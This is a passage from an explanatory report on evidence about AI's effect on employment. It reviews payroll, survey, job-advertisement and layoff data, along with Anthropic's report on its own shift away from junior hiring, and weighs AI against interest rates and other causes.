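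Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) argues that interest rates may have hurt entry-level jobs more than AI has. It draws partly on a survey of local businesses by the Federal Reserve's regional banks. In January 2026 these businesses reported that AI had so far had a limited effect on employment, though one IT services firm had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead.

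Researchers can run the same comparison on earlier years to see whether the gap was already opening. They can also compare young workers with older ones in the same occupations. If clerks over 35 have fallen as far behind nurses over 35 as young clerks have behind young nurses, the cause is probably something that affects clerks in general. But this check would miss the effect of AI if it replaced clerks of all ages equally.

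### The 19 per cent gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which they revised in August. They use records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

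The data show no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed groups now have 89 and the others 110, so the exposed groups' figure is 19 per cent lower. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

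About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Exposed occupations might not have grown as fast even without AI.

The gap is also compatible with stable employment overall, because it affects few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7 per cent of the jobs in ADP's data in November 2022, and somewhat more than half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 per cent shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to less than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A similar gap among workers in their forties would be much more visible in the totals.

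By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows that employment has fallen sharply among young software developers and noticeably among young customer service staff, but has grown among older workers in both occupations. Among home health aides, who have little exposure, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

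Reduced hiring of young people into exposed jobs accounts for most of the gap. Workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and the decline has been at least as large for young people in exposed occupations as for their peers elsewhere. Displacement has come through fewer new hires, with few redundancies, which is the order of events that Axios predicted in 2025.

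Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude from those in which Claude mostly helps. Employment of young workers fell where automation was common. Its growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) higher on automation. There was no such decline where AI mostly helps, and for workers over 40, more use of this kind was associated with slightly higher employment. Base pay has hardly adjusted so far.

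This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved. High interest rates would discourage hiring, but it isn't obvious why they would do so mainly for young people in occupations where Claude does whole tasks. However, the classification of occupations depends on the users of one company's AI.

### How much of the gap survives adjustment

The study's authors call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in some other respect. For this they used firms in the data since 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

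| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap on this measure, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a disadvantage of about 19 points for exposed occupations to a small advantage, so the data are consistent with either a large effect or no effect.

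The result for education is hard to interpret. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment rightly removes that part of the gap. But AI is good at the written knowledge that degrees certify, so the adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which slightly favours AI as the explanation.

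A general hiring slowdown could also explain some of the gap. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze affects that age group most. However, the researchers found a similar pattern among workers aged 18 to 21.

Another problem is that exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed ones had roughly returned to their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. However, according to the dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

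Finally, ADP's data overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations compared with American employers as a whole. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that the difference between the sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. After the researchers improved how they match jobs to occupations, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the method.

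### What the public data add

Government data cover the whole country, though in less detail. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. It measures how far young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen behind other young workers, then subtracts the corresponding gap among people aged 30 to 49.

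Up to June 2025 the result was about 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. From July 2025 to September 2026 it was about 12 per cent. Even then, young people's employment was nearly unchanged in exposed occupations, while it grew by about 8 per cent in others.

The later figure is consistent with agents being the cause, since agent use took off in the same months, but it is fragile. The gap shrinks to about 2 per cent if every combination of occupation and state is weighted equally rather than by size. ADP's data also showed a 15 per cent gap by July 2025, when the household survey still showed almost none. The two measures differ, but both should have picked up a large national change.

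Employers' records, which the government publishes by industry and state, give stronger evidence of a decline. Meng and Chen cite Tucker of the US Census Bureau, who found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell by 12.4 per cent relative to others by mid-2025. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy.

These records make it less certain that the relative decline in employment comes mainly from reduced hiring, because the answer depends on which hires are counted. A temp who starts in January and leaves in February counts as one hire and one departure, but doesn't change employment at the end of March. If researchers count every hire, departures account for about four-fifths of the recent relative decline in Meng and Chen's data. If they count only recruits who are still there at the end of the quarter, lower hiring accounts for about three-fifths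 of the same decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Reduced hiring still looks like the main source of the decline in ADP's data, but researchers can't tell from the public records how many young people have lost jobs they already had.

### The same gap after 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen then applied the 2023 exposure scores to two periods when generative AI couldn't have been the cause. The table gives changes in employment in the 21 states with records for all three periods. I­t compares ages 22–24 with ages 35–44:

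| | After the 2001 recession | After the 2008–09 recession | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for young exposed workers | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row is almost the same each time. Employers in these industries seem to cut back on beginners when business is bad, whatever the reason. A gap of about 16 per cent between young and experienced workers is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that AI is the cause.

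In both earlier periods, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas their employment has recently held up or grown slightly. There has also been no recession this time. In three-year periods without a downturn between 2004 and 2019, the same measure mostly stayed between −8 and +9 per cent, so the recent fall is unusual for a growing economy.

Conditions have clearly changed for young workers, but the change may have affected whole sectors of the economy rather than only the more exposed industries. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, they got a gap at least as large as the original about 12 per cent of the time. They also examined the earlier recessions after they knew their main results, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on exact comparisons.

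### Longer searches for work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving their jobs faster.

That agrees with ADP's data and comes from a different kind of evidence. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed similarly report that the chance of finding a job fell most for people with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations. But this group is too small to explain the national decline, and less exposed workers account for roughly half of it. The paper calls AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor".

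The Dallas Fed found that the share of young people entering the labour market who got work in the most exposed group of occupations in their first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. The share who got work in low-exposure occupations held steady.

Other studies find smaller effects. Anthropic's March 2026 report *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Massenkoff and McCrory, found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed on its own measure. Those workers are more likely to be older, female, well educated and well paid. This mix may explain part of the disagreement with Kaymak, who measured exposure by what AI can do instead of what people use Claude for. Almost no study finds a decline among older, well-paid workers.

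Graduates who have never had a job are hard to include in such comparisons, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last occupation. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at all graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. It finds no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

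Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but again there was no significant increase in 2026. This result helps test the most alarming predictions, since Amodei's forecast was about the entry-level jobs that recent graduates seek. It doesn't rule out a modest rise, because the survey reaches a limited number of recent graduates each summer.

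Averages for all graduates can also hide what happens to some of them. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by subject. For those with the most exposed degrees, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both this study and Fairlie and Wu's can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and the lost earnings wouldn't appear in Fairlie and Wu's measure.

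Recent college graduates used to find work faster than people with only a high school education, but that advantage has been shrinking. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* reports earlier research in which Kaymak traced the decline back to about 2000, so AI may be worsening an older trend.

### What a null result can exclude

The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly found no clear effect of AI on American employment. Its first analysis examined whether the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk should be shrinking. The researchers instead found broad stability. EconoTimes reports that the latest analysis, from 14 October 2026, also found no clear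 link between AI use and employment.

A study that finds no effect on employment doesn't show that AI has cost no jobs, because the effect may be too small for the study to detect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large job losses could be without contradicting the data.

Meng and Chen started from surveys in which workers reported how much time AI saves them. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours, and it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of those hours overall. Meng and Chen then considered an extreme case in which employers turn every saved hour into lost jobs. With about 160 million workers in the US, that would be roughly 2 to 3.5 million jobs.

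The benchmark for the extreme case is 0.36, because each hour spent with AI saves about 0.36 hours. Yale's comparison, re-estimated from survey data, allows for a loss of up to 0.39 per hour of AI use. If staff in an occupation spend a tenth of their time using AI, the extreme case would cut employment there by about 3.5 per cent, while the data rule out only losses larger than about 3.8 per cent. A second comparison, based on work by Chandar, has a limit further above its benchmark, at 0.45 against 0.35.

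The main null results can't rule out even the possibility that all the hours saved turned into lost jobs, but they don't support it either. In the re-estimate of Yale's comparison, exposed occupations did about 1 per cent better than the others, but the range, from 5 per cent worse to 8 per cent better, is too wide to be of much help.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Workers' use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's observed exposure.
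- An hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- No other trend affects exposed occupations differently.
- Displaced workers don't affect the comparison group. If they move into less exposed occupations, the measured gap exaggerates the loss.
- The people in the time-use survey are comparable with those in the employment data.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also thin. In an earlier version with far fewer simulations, one variant of the comparison appeared to exclude the extreme case. Meng and Chen also made several of their choices after seeing the results. The 0.39 figure is therefore not a precise limit, but the general point holds because small time savings can produce only small employment effects, which are hard to find in survey data.

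Null results will become more informative as AI use grows. If workers spent twice as many hours using AI and the employment comparison gave the same result, the limit would fall to about 0.2, which would comfortably exclude the extreme case.

### Denmark and other countries

A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard comes closer to testing whether AI is the cause because it records which workplaces encourage their staff to use AI. As Meng and Chen describe it, young people's employment in exposed jobs has declined in Denmark too. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the decline to be concentrated in the workplaces that encourage its use, but they report that it isn't.

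Meng and Chen also use the Danish data to calculate a tighter limit. If older workers lost no jobs, lost jobs for young workers could account for at most about 36 per cent of the time AI saves in these workplaces, or 43 per cent with a different estimate of how much encouragement raises AI use. Both limits are well below the 100 per cent that would mean all the saved time became job losses, but they depend on the assumption that extra users save as much time as existing ones.

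The Danish evidence is probably the best so far against a large effect, but it could miss some effects. Employees may use AI without encouragement, and a company may hire fewer graduates because it expects AI to improve, whether or not its staff use it yet. The Danish results may also not apply to countries where employers use AI differently.

Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is mixed. SIEPR reports that researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in Britain. In France, according to Meng and Chen, employers hire fewer young people on permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs, but also end fewer of those contracts. Rules protecting long-serving staff can also produce a gap between young and old workers, according to a Swedish study, because employers making cuts must start with the newest employees.

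### Missing jobs and low unemployment

The Burning Glass Institute estimates that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had followed a trend. Unlike a count of layoffs, the estimate includes jobs that employers never created, but it depends heavily on the choice of trend line.

If a country's office jobs rise from 60 million to 61.2 million in three years, the shortfall is about 1.5 million jobs against a trend of 1.5 per cent annual growth, but only about 600,000 against a trend of 1 per cent. A trend that includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 would probably be too steep, so part of the shortfall would just reflect the end of the boom. Even a well-chosen trend can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates or anything else that slowed hiring.

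The national figures are less alarming. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, slightly below its June level, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. A month without job growth would normally push unemployment up, but retirements and the government's immigration crackdown have reduced the number of people looking for work (Fortune, 2026). In 2023 and 2024 the economy had to add about 155,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. A Federal Reserve study suggests that number may now be close to zero.

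Low unemployment is therefore less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago. It still counts against the idea that AI has already put millions out of work, since anyone who had lost a job and was looking for another would appear in the figures. Long-term unemployment is more worrying. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that for most groups a larger share of the unemployed have been searching for at least six months than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be in this position, though their advantage is shrinking.

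### Data that would separate AI from other causes

Better estimates of exposure won't settle the argument, because exposed occupations differ from others in too many ways. Meng and Chen want the organisations that track employment to report how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. If employment among young workers fell in occupations where people use AI heavily, but not in equally exposed occupations where people use it little, AI would be a much more likely cause.

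Records from individual employers would help more. Ideally, they would link a firm's AI use to its vacancies, hires, resignations and dismissals, and would record the AI use before the hiring decision. The competing explanations make different predictions about such data:

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AI | Junior hiring falls after a firm automates junior tasks, but not at similar firms that haven't |
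| Interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that depend on borrowing, and recovers when rates fall |
| End of the pandemic boom | Hiring falls most at firms that expanded fastest in 2021 and 2022 |

The payroll gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which already counts somewhat against the second explanation.

A simple comparison of firms with and without AI could mislead, because growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, which would make it look good for jobs, and firms in trouble may buy it to cut costs, which would make it look bad. A large employer could avoid this problem by introducing agents in randomly chosen departments first and comparing hiring there with hiring in the departments still waiting.

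Even that experiment would miss employers who stop hiring in anticipation, like the IT services firm that paused its plans while it thought about AI. To find them, researchers would have to ask managers, when a post falls vacant, whether they intend to fill it and, if not, why.

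## What employers have done to hiring and headcount

Payroll records show that young people have more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI, but not whether the employers who stopped recruiting them use it. Several economists have therefore compared companies instead of occupations, and found that companies more exposed to AI have advertised fewer jobs, or employed relatively fewer juniors, than others. There is much less evidence of redundancies.

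### Inferring exposure from share prices

Borri and colleagues have the most recent company data on agents. Companies rarely publish how much work they give to agents, so the researchers infer each company's exposure from its share price.

They start with OpenRouter's records of how many tokens agents use. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 0.3 per cent in January 2025 to 76.8 per cent in September 2026, with a reversal in mid-2025:

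| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3 per cent |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4 per cent |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5 per cent |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5 per cent |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9 per cent |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8 per cent |

The share has risen every month since 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent that could work on longer tasks with less supervision.

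The researchers then check whether a company's shares do better or worse in weeks when agent use grows quickly. For each company they estimate:

weekly share return = constant + (agent beta × growth in agent use) + (market beta × return on the whole market) + unexplained part

The market term keeps a general rise in share prices from looking like an effect of agents. The researchers repeat the estimate every month, using the latest 26 weeks. A company has a high agent beta if its shares usually beat the market in weeks when agent use jumps, and a negative one if they usually fall behind.

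A high beta suggests that investors think the company gains when agents spread, but it doesn't show why. The company might sell AI products, expect to save on wages or just be popular with people who like AI shares. Makers of consumer durables, such as cars, have the highest average beta, though one would expect agents to matter more in other industries.

The measure has some connection to what companies do. A company whose beta was one standard deviation higher was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its official filings over the next six months. That is an increase of about a quarter, since 5.5 per cent of the observations included such a mention. Managers at companies with higher betas were also slightly more likely to bring up agents in calls with investors.

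### Fewer job advertisements at exposed companies

The job data come from Lightcast, which collects advertisements from company websites and job boards. Borri and colleagues matched 34.8 million American advertisements to 1,784 listed companies. They compared the number of advertisements each company posted each month with its average over the previous three months, and adjusted for industry, size, sales growth and several other characteristics.

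They also ran a separate comparison around the release of Claude Code 2.0. For this they used each company's beta from three days before the release, so that later share prices couldn't affect it. The table shows how much lower the growth in advertisements was at a company with a beta one standard deviation higher:

| Comparison | Over six months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all months | 2.11 per cent | 3.20 per cent |
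| After Claude Code 2.0 | 4.73 per cent | 4.33 per cent |

The average company posts about 334 job advertisements a month. With a further adjustment for exposure to AI in general, the estimated drop after the release is about 82 advertisements out of 2,006 over six months.

Over the nine months after the release, the most exposed quarter of companies posted about 1 per cent fewer job advertisements than just before it, while the least exposed quarter posted about 7 per cent more. Much of the difference comes from growth that the most exposed companies missed, as with the payroll gap among young workers.

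The decline is in posts below senior level. The next table gives the change over six months for each standard deviation of exposure, after adjusting for exposure to AI in general:

| Type of advertisement | Change |
|---|---|
| Senior job titles | −0.4 per cent |
| All other titles | −4.5 per cent |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5 per cent |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9 per cent |
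| Up to one year's experience | −3.3 per cent |
| Two or more years' experience | −3.5 per cent |

The figures for senior titles and for six or more years' experience are indistinguishable from zero. But senior titles make up only 11 per cent of advertisements, so the "other" group includes almost all the rest. Jobs asking for a year's experience or less declined no faster than jobs asking for two years or more. This differs from the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, where the decline is concentrated among workers in their early twenties. If agents caused both patterns, they seem to affect people several years into a career as well as beginners.

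Advertised pay was about 0.6 per cent higher after six months at companies with a beta one standard deviation higher, a difference that is also indistinguishable from zero. This average can hide changes in pay for a particular job, because an employer that stops advertising junior posts raises its average advertised salary without paying anyone more.

### Reasons to doubt that agents explain the gap

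The timing is the best evidence that agents are involved. A company's beta had no clear relationship with its job advertising in any month between January 2024 and the release, but the relationship was negative in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. Exposure to AI in general did not predict fewer job advertisements once the researchers took agents into account.

The pattern across jobs and industries fits less well with the idea that coding agents are replacing staff. If they were, technology companies should have cut back first, but the estimated decline for them is small and indistinguishable from zero. The largest, 6.7 per cent, is for health companies. Advertisements for production and transport workers fell by 2.8 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure, about as much as those for sales and office staff, even though agents can't do work such as driving a delivery lorry.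 The decline was no clearer in occupations with high exposure scores, whether the researchers used scores from Eloundou and colleagues or from Anthropic.

These companies may have become more cautious about hiring in general, perhaps because they expected AI to reduce their need for staff or wanted to save money to pay for it. Or something unrelated to agents may have affected both their share prices and their recruitment. The study's method can't fully separate these explanations, because it assumes that companies with high and low betas would have followed the same path without the release.

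The data have other limits too:

- OpenRouter's small slice of the world's AI traffic may not reflect how a bank or an insurer uses agents.
- Twenty-six weeks of share prices give a noisy estimate of a company's exposure. Noise of this kind usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.
- Exposure to agents explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in advertising between companies, so most of what determines whether a company recruits has nothing to do with this measure.
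- The study compares companies with one another. It can't show how many advertisements agents have removed from the economy as a whole, because people may have found openings at less exposed companies.

Posting fewer job advertisements is also different from making people redundant, and may not even shrink the workforce. Employers advertise partly to replace people who leave. Fewer people are leaving now, so a company can keep its headcount steady with fewer advertisements.

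The study is good evidence that hiring changed at certain companies in late 2025, and moderate evidence that agents contributed to the change.

### Companies that rewrite jobs instead of cutting them

A company can also keep advertising a job while changing what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured how much of this happened before agents became widely used. They sampled 9.4 million of the more than 188 million US job advertisements that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether generative AI could substantially cut the time each task takes. This gave every advertisement its own exposure score, so two accountants' jobs could have different scores.

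Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. To explain the fall, the researchers separated changes in which jobs companies advertise from changes in the tasks within those jobs.

The method is easiest to see with two jobs. Half of a company's advertisements are for data analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for account managers, with an exposure of 0.3, so the average is 0.45. A year later the analysts' share is down to 40 per cent. The company has also replaced some of the account managers' report writing with client visits, which reduces their exposure to 0.2. The new average is 0.36, and the fall of 0.09 has three parts:

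| Part | Calculation | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reallocation between jobs | 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.3) | 0.03 |
| Redesign of a job | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) | 0.05 |
| Both together | 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.2) | 0.01 |

In the data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation explains 52 per cent of the decline, redesign 39.5 per cent and the combination of the two 8.5 per cent. Among senior jobs, reallocation explains about 71 per cent. The changes in junior jobs were more mixed, so a graduate may find fewer openings of some kinds and different duties in the rest.

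The redesign figure supports Garicano's view that jobs can outlast some of their tasks. It also shows a weakness of fixed exposure scores, which miss changes in what an occupation involves. But Wang and colleagues don't explain why the advertisements changed. Exposure started to fall about when technology companies slowed their hiring. It then partly recovered while AI use was still growing, although one would expect it to keep falling if AI were the only cause. Employers may also have started writing advertisements with chatbots, which could change the tasks listed without changing the job.

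Borri and colleagues summarise two other studies that look inside companies. Hampole, Papanikolaou and co-authors find that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that much of the effect on employment is offset because staff move to other tasks and companies that adopt AI grow. If AI removes 10 per cent of the work at a company with 100 staff, and the company grows by 8 per cent, it needs about 97 people. A study that measured only headcount might therefore miss a large change in the company's tasks. This is the "excited" argument applied to one company, though the growth may come at competitors' expense, as with the Finnish firms.

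Hosseini and Lichtinger use American résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that have begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI into their work with companies that haven't. They find that junior employment has declined at the recruiting companies relative to the others. Such recruitment is more direct evidence of AI adoption than a share price, because it shows that the employer has decided to use the technology. However, these companies may be reorganising for other reasons too, and a relative decline doesn't mean that they dismissed anyone.

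Investors seem to have expected some savings of this kind. Borri and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt, Schubert and co-authors, who found that companies whose staff did more work exposed to AI gained value after ChatGPT's release and then advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations.

### The 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, by the government's count, so the layoffs attributed to AI make up roughly 0.3 per cent of the total. Even if AI caused ten times as many layoffs as companies attributed to it, its share would be about 3 per cent.

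The monthly figures are also uneven. Companies blamed AI for only about 1,200 layoffs in October 2026, a quarter of the monthly average, so a few large announcements could quickly change the totals.

Counts like this depend on what employers choose to say. International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) describes the figure as announced cuts. A company may make some of these cuts by not replacing people who leave, so fewer people may be made redundant than the headline suggests. But the count misses any employer that cuts staff without giving a reason.

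Some employers probably exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Shareholders may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people in 2021 or that its sales are disappointing. Wilkins warns against blaming AI alone, because there is still little evidence that it has made workplaces more productive. He cites the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. But this is weak evidence against automation, because the busiest staff may be the most likely to use AI, and a company can cut jobs and leave the remaining staff with longer hours.

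Other employers probably understate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI can upset staff and customers, and an employer may not cut jobs until long after it has automated the work. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). For example, a company that automates its accounts department in 2026 and dismisses the clerks during a recession in 2028 may well attribute the layoffs to the recession.

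Briggs's finding also makes the low number of layoffs less reassuring. Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, but that most of the layoffs probably won't happen until a recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Sceptics in the article say that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. A manager whose standing depends on team size, for example, has little reason to offer cuts. That would protect staff in good years but much less in a crisis, when somebody more senior makes the decision.

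Goldman's analysts see AI's effect more clearly in hiring than in layoffs. In August 2026 they said the effect was limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins reports that by late October Goldman had said in a memo that it had spread beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### What executives report

More than four in five executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years, according to a survey published in February 2026. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

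The survey is consistent with the findings on job advertisements. The estimate by Borri and colleagues amounts to about 14 fewer advertisements a month at a company that posts 334, which a chief executive could easily overlook or put down to a slow year. Respondents asked about AI's effect on employment may also think of layoffs rather than vacancies that never opened. The survey also came out before most of the growth in agent use. It is good evidence that large AI-related job cuts were rare until the end of 2025, but it can't rule out a gradual fall in recruitment since then.

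### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic has probably gone further than any other company in giving work to agents and publishing the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research division the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

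An hour of agent time does not equal an hour of replaced labour. The measure counts how long agents run in employee-directed sessions and compares this with a 40-hour week for each employee, and several agents can run at once. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so if agent hours were equivalent to hours of replaced labour, the company would be doing the work of some 37,000 people. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

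Since early 2025, junior staff have fallen from 27 per cent of technical hires to 9 per cent, and from 21 per cent of all technical employees to 14 per cent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the report at length, adds that advertisements for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its managers in April, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software said AI had led them to recruit fewer people.

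These percentages don't mean that Anthropic has fewer junior engineers. The company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff went from 61 to 56 per cent of the workforce. If all these changes had happened over the same period, a company that started with 1,000 employees would have gone from about 128 junior technical staff to about 235:

- **Before:** 1,000 × 0.61 × 0.21 = 128
- **After:** 3,000 × 0.56 × 0.14 = 235

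The number of juniors has very probably risen, although this is a rough calculation because the periods don't match exactly. The number of new junior recruits is less certain. Juniors made up 9 per cent of technical hires instead of 27, so total technical hiring would have had to triple to keep the number of junior recruits steady. The report says only that technical hiring has continued to grow.

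Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains the preference for experienced people by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. This resembles Gans's model, in which an expert with an agent no longer needs a junior. But a company that triples in size also needs experienced people to run its new teams, which could explain part of the shift.

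### Why the rest of the staff are still needed

Anthropic's engineers now submit about five times as many changes to its code as they did in December 2025. Researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters produced much more code afterwards. Engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. The researchers warn that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more business, and that engineers chose when to adopt the tools. Those about to start a large project may have had the most reason to do so.

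The company still needs people because its agents have to wait for human input, which takes up about 80 per cent of the time in their interactive sessions. Employees spend about 22 per cent of their time managing agents, up from 10 per cent. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. As in the break-even example for deployment, the time people spend checking limits how much labour a company can save.

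Agents may also be making it harder for juniors to learn. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that people had started turning first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported fewer opportunities for mentoring. A company can cope for a while by hiring people who learned elsewhere. If most employers did the same, experienced staff would become scarce and expensive, and some companies would have a reason to train beginners again.

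### Why Anthropic may not be typical

Anthropic differs from other employers mainly in how fast it is growing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Few companies could use so much extra output. An insurer that gained as much productivity but sold the same number of policies would need fewer staff, so Anthropic's experience may understate the redundancies that agents could cause elsewhere.

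In other respects, Anthropic's example may overstate how quickly other employers will change. Anthropic makes the model its employees use, and many of them are experts in it. Much of its work is programming, where agents are furthest ahead. It is a young company, with far fewer old systems to connect than a bank or a hospital. It can also attract plenty of experienced engineers, which makes it easier to do without juniors.

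Anthropic also has an interest in the story, because a report that Claude has transformed its maker is good advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. But a slowdown in junior hiring is awkward publicity for a company whose chief executive has warned about it, and Anthropic doesn't play it down in the report.

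Anthropic tries to protect its staff by offering them shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles. The report concedes that these measures don't address the slowdown in junior hiring, because they "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".
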